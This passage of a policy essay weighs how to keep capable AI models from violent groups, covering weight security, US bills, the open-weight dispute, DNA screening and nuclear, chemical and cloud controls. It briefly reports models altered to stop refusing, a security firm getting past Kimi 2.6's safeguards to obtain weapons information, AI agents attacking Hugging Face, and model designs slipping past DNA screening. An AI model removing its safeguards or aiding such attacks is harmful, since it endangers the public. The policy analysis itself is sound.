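Testing a model only when a company applies for a licence to release it may be too late to prevent a leak, because the weights may already have been on the company's servers for months. Evaluators who test the model before the company uses it internally could ask for better protection earlier. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and companies would probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

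Blocking a model's release lowers the chance of a leak, because fewer partners need copies and fewer people need access. The weights still exist, though, and a model that the government has declared too dangerous to sell would be an attractive target for theft.

It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing open. AP reports that Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. A federal law could also weaken the existing rules. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three newer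 bills would override stronger state laws.

Another bill would produce federal guidance on how to resist distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would protect the companies' investment more than it would protect the public from terrorists, because a distilled copy tends to lack whatever the original model's filters block.

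### The dispute over open-weight models

Protecting closed weights achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that someone publishes an equally dangerous model within a year, and an independent 20 per cent chance that the closed one leaks. The chance that a violent group could get such a model is then 92 per cent. Cutting the chance of a leak to 2 per cent lowers this only to about 90 per cent. If the chance of publication were 10 per cent, the same improvement in security would lower the total from 28 to about 12 per cent.

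Officials have already written this reasoning into rules. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, and the American export control, since withdrawn, did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open model.

None of the laws in the table prohibits developers from publishing model weights. Under SB 53, publishing weights counts as deployment, so a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or at the same time as the weights. The European Commission can order a recall, but this can't retrieve copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

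In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers to keep it this way. According to CBS News, the companies argued that open models "broaden defensive capability" and let outsiders find and fix flaws. They also argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. The companies also have commercial motives, since open models can bring in customers for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud.

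Their argument is strongest for computer security, where a defender can use a model to repair software within days. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company needed open models to investigate. The argument is weaker for biology, where defences take much longer to prepare.

The case against publishing a model's weights is that publication is permanent and that users can remove the safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose weights have been changed to stop them refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. His company also got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and obtained what it called dangerous information about bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard sells protection against such problems. CBS News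 mentions no comparison with what a search engine would have provided, so the test is better evidence about the safeguards than about how much the model would help an attacker.

Amodei also disputes the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him. Neither side has much evidence. Outside researchers have learned a lot from open models about how to remove refusals and how to make them more durable, but so far removing them has been easier.

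The two sides are closer than they seem, since Amodei doesn't want a ban either and has called for testing instead. Any remaining disagreement would have to be about whether a government could block the publication of a particular model if tests showed that it gave substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a rule would not affect most open models, and it would apply before publication, because testing afterwards is too late.

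The leading open-weight models are harder to control because they are Chinese. An American or European rule can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China, and copies would reach other countries quickly. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two Republican committee chairmen proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. The ban is meant to reduce American dependence on these models and the risk of compromised software, and it wouldn't stop a terrorist group from downloading them. The report behind the proposal found that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, so a wider ban would meet resistance from American businesses.

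### Controls that still work after a leak

A group with a capable model, whether stolen or downloaded, still has to obtain materials for most of the attacks people fear. The people who guard or sell those materials can deny the group access without knowing anything about AI.

The legal basis for securing nuclear material is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, strengthened by an amendment that took effect in 2016. Members must protect civilian material in use, storage and transport, and protect nuclear facilities against sabotage. Resolution 1540 puts a broader duty on every country. However, the convention does not cover military stocks, which contain most of the world's highly enriched uranium. Each government also judges its own security, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can send advisers only when a country invites them.

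Bunn's calculation shows why this control would still be useful after a leak. With his inputs, halving the chance that a group obtains material lowers the ten-year risk of an attack from 29 to about 16 per cent. If a leaked model had raised the chance of making a working weapon from 40 to 60 per cent, the same measure would lower the risk from 41 to about 23 per cent. Both reductions are a little under half.

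DNA screening plays a similar role in biology, though it has much less legal backing. A company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks the customer's identity. Many of the largest suppliers do this voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The heads of the leading AI companies have since asked Congress to make screening mandatory. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

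As long as screening is voluntary, a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another. Screening can also miss what it is meant to catch, and some of Mythos 5's designs got past it in Anthropic's test. It does not cover someone who takes a dangerous strain from a laboratory or from nature, though the United States and some other countries partly address this with separate rules on who may keep such strains.

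Chemical rules are older and stricter in some places. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. Since 2021, EU law has barred the public from buying some ingredients of home-made explosives without a licence and required sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In the United States, a federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks against theft, but Congress let it expire in July 2023, and attempts to renew it failed over the next two years.

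Many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses, which limits how strict such rules can be. The Islamic State used chlorine in attacks, but cities need it to treat drinking water. Sellers' reports of suspicious orders therefore matter as much as bans, and they depend on a shop assistant or sales manager noticing that an order makes no sense for the customer.

Cloud companies could provide another check, because a group that can't buy a large server may rent one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the Biden administration didn't finalize the rule before leaving office. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. That rule is about competition with China.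 A violent group would need perhaps eight chips for a few weeks, so its order would look like any start-up's.

Customer checks would make it harder to rent a server anonymously and would leave a record for the police, but they can't affect a group that buys its own machines. Providers also generally don't look at what their customers run, for good privacy reasons, so they would not know that a customer was running a stolen model.

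### Time and materials

Preventing leaks delays malicious groups' access to a model's capabilities. If open-weight models catch up with a closed one after seven months, perfect security for the closed model denies a group its help for only those seven months, or about 12 per cent of a five-year period. A control on materials that stops half of all attempts would do so throughout the five years, even when groups use an open-weight model or no model at all.

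This comparison somewhat understates the value of weight security, because developers keep releasing better models. If they protect each new one, a group without access stays seven months behind the frontier. The benefit of that delay depends on what defenders do with it, and software companies can do much more in seven months than health agencies can.

Weight security and material controls also help against different attacks. Material controls can't stop someone who uses a model to break into a computer network or forge a message from a foreign minister, because he needs no uranium, DNA or precursor chemicals. The months of delay that weight security provides are more useful against those attacks. They are almost no use against a nuclear explosive, for which the guards at the storage site matter most.

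Another reason to favour physical controls for the worst attacks is that they burden fewer people. The strictest security for model weights could slow every researcher at a frontier company, and it has to work at all the companies with comparable models. Screening DNA orders affects only people who order DNA, most of whom have a laboratory address and can easily explain what the DNA is for.

AI can still weaken some physical controls, though. DNA screening is the clearest example, because a better model may design sequences that today's software misses. A developer usually learns from its own tests, before release, whether its model can do this. If it shares the results with the companies that screen orders, they can start improving their software before the model leaks or someone publishes an equally capable one.
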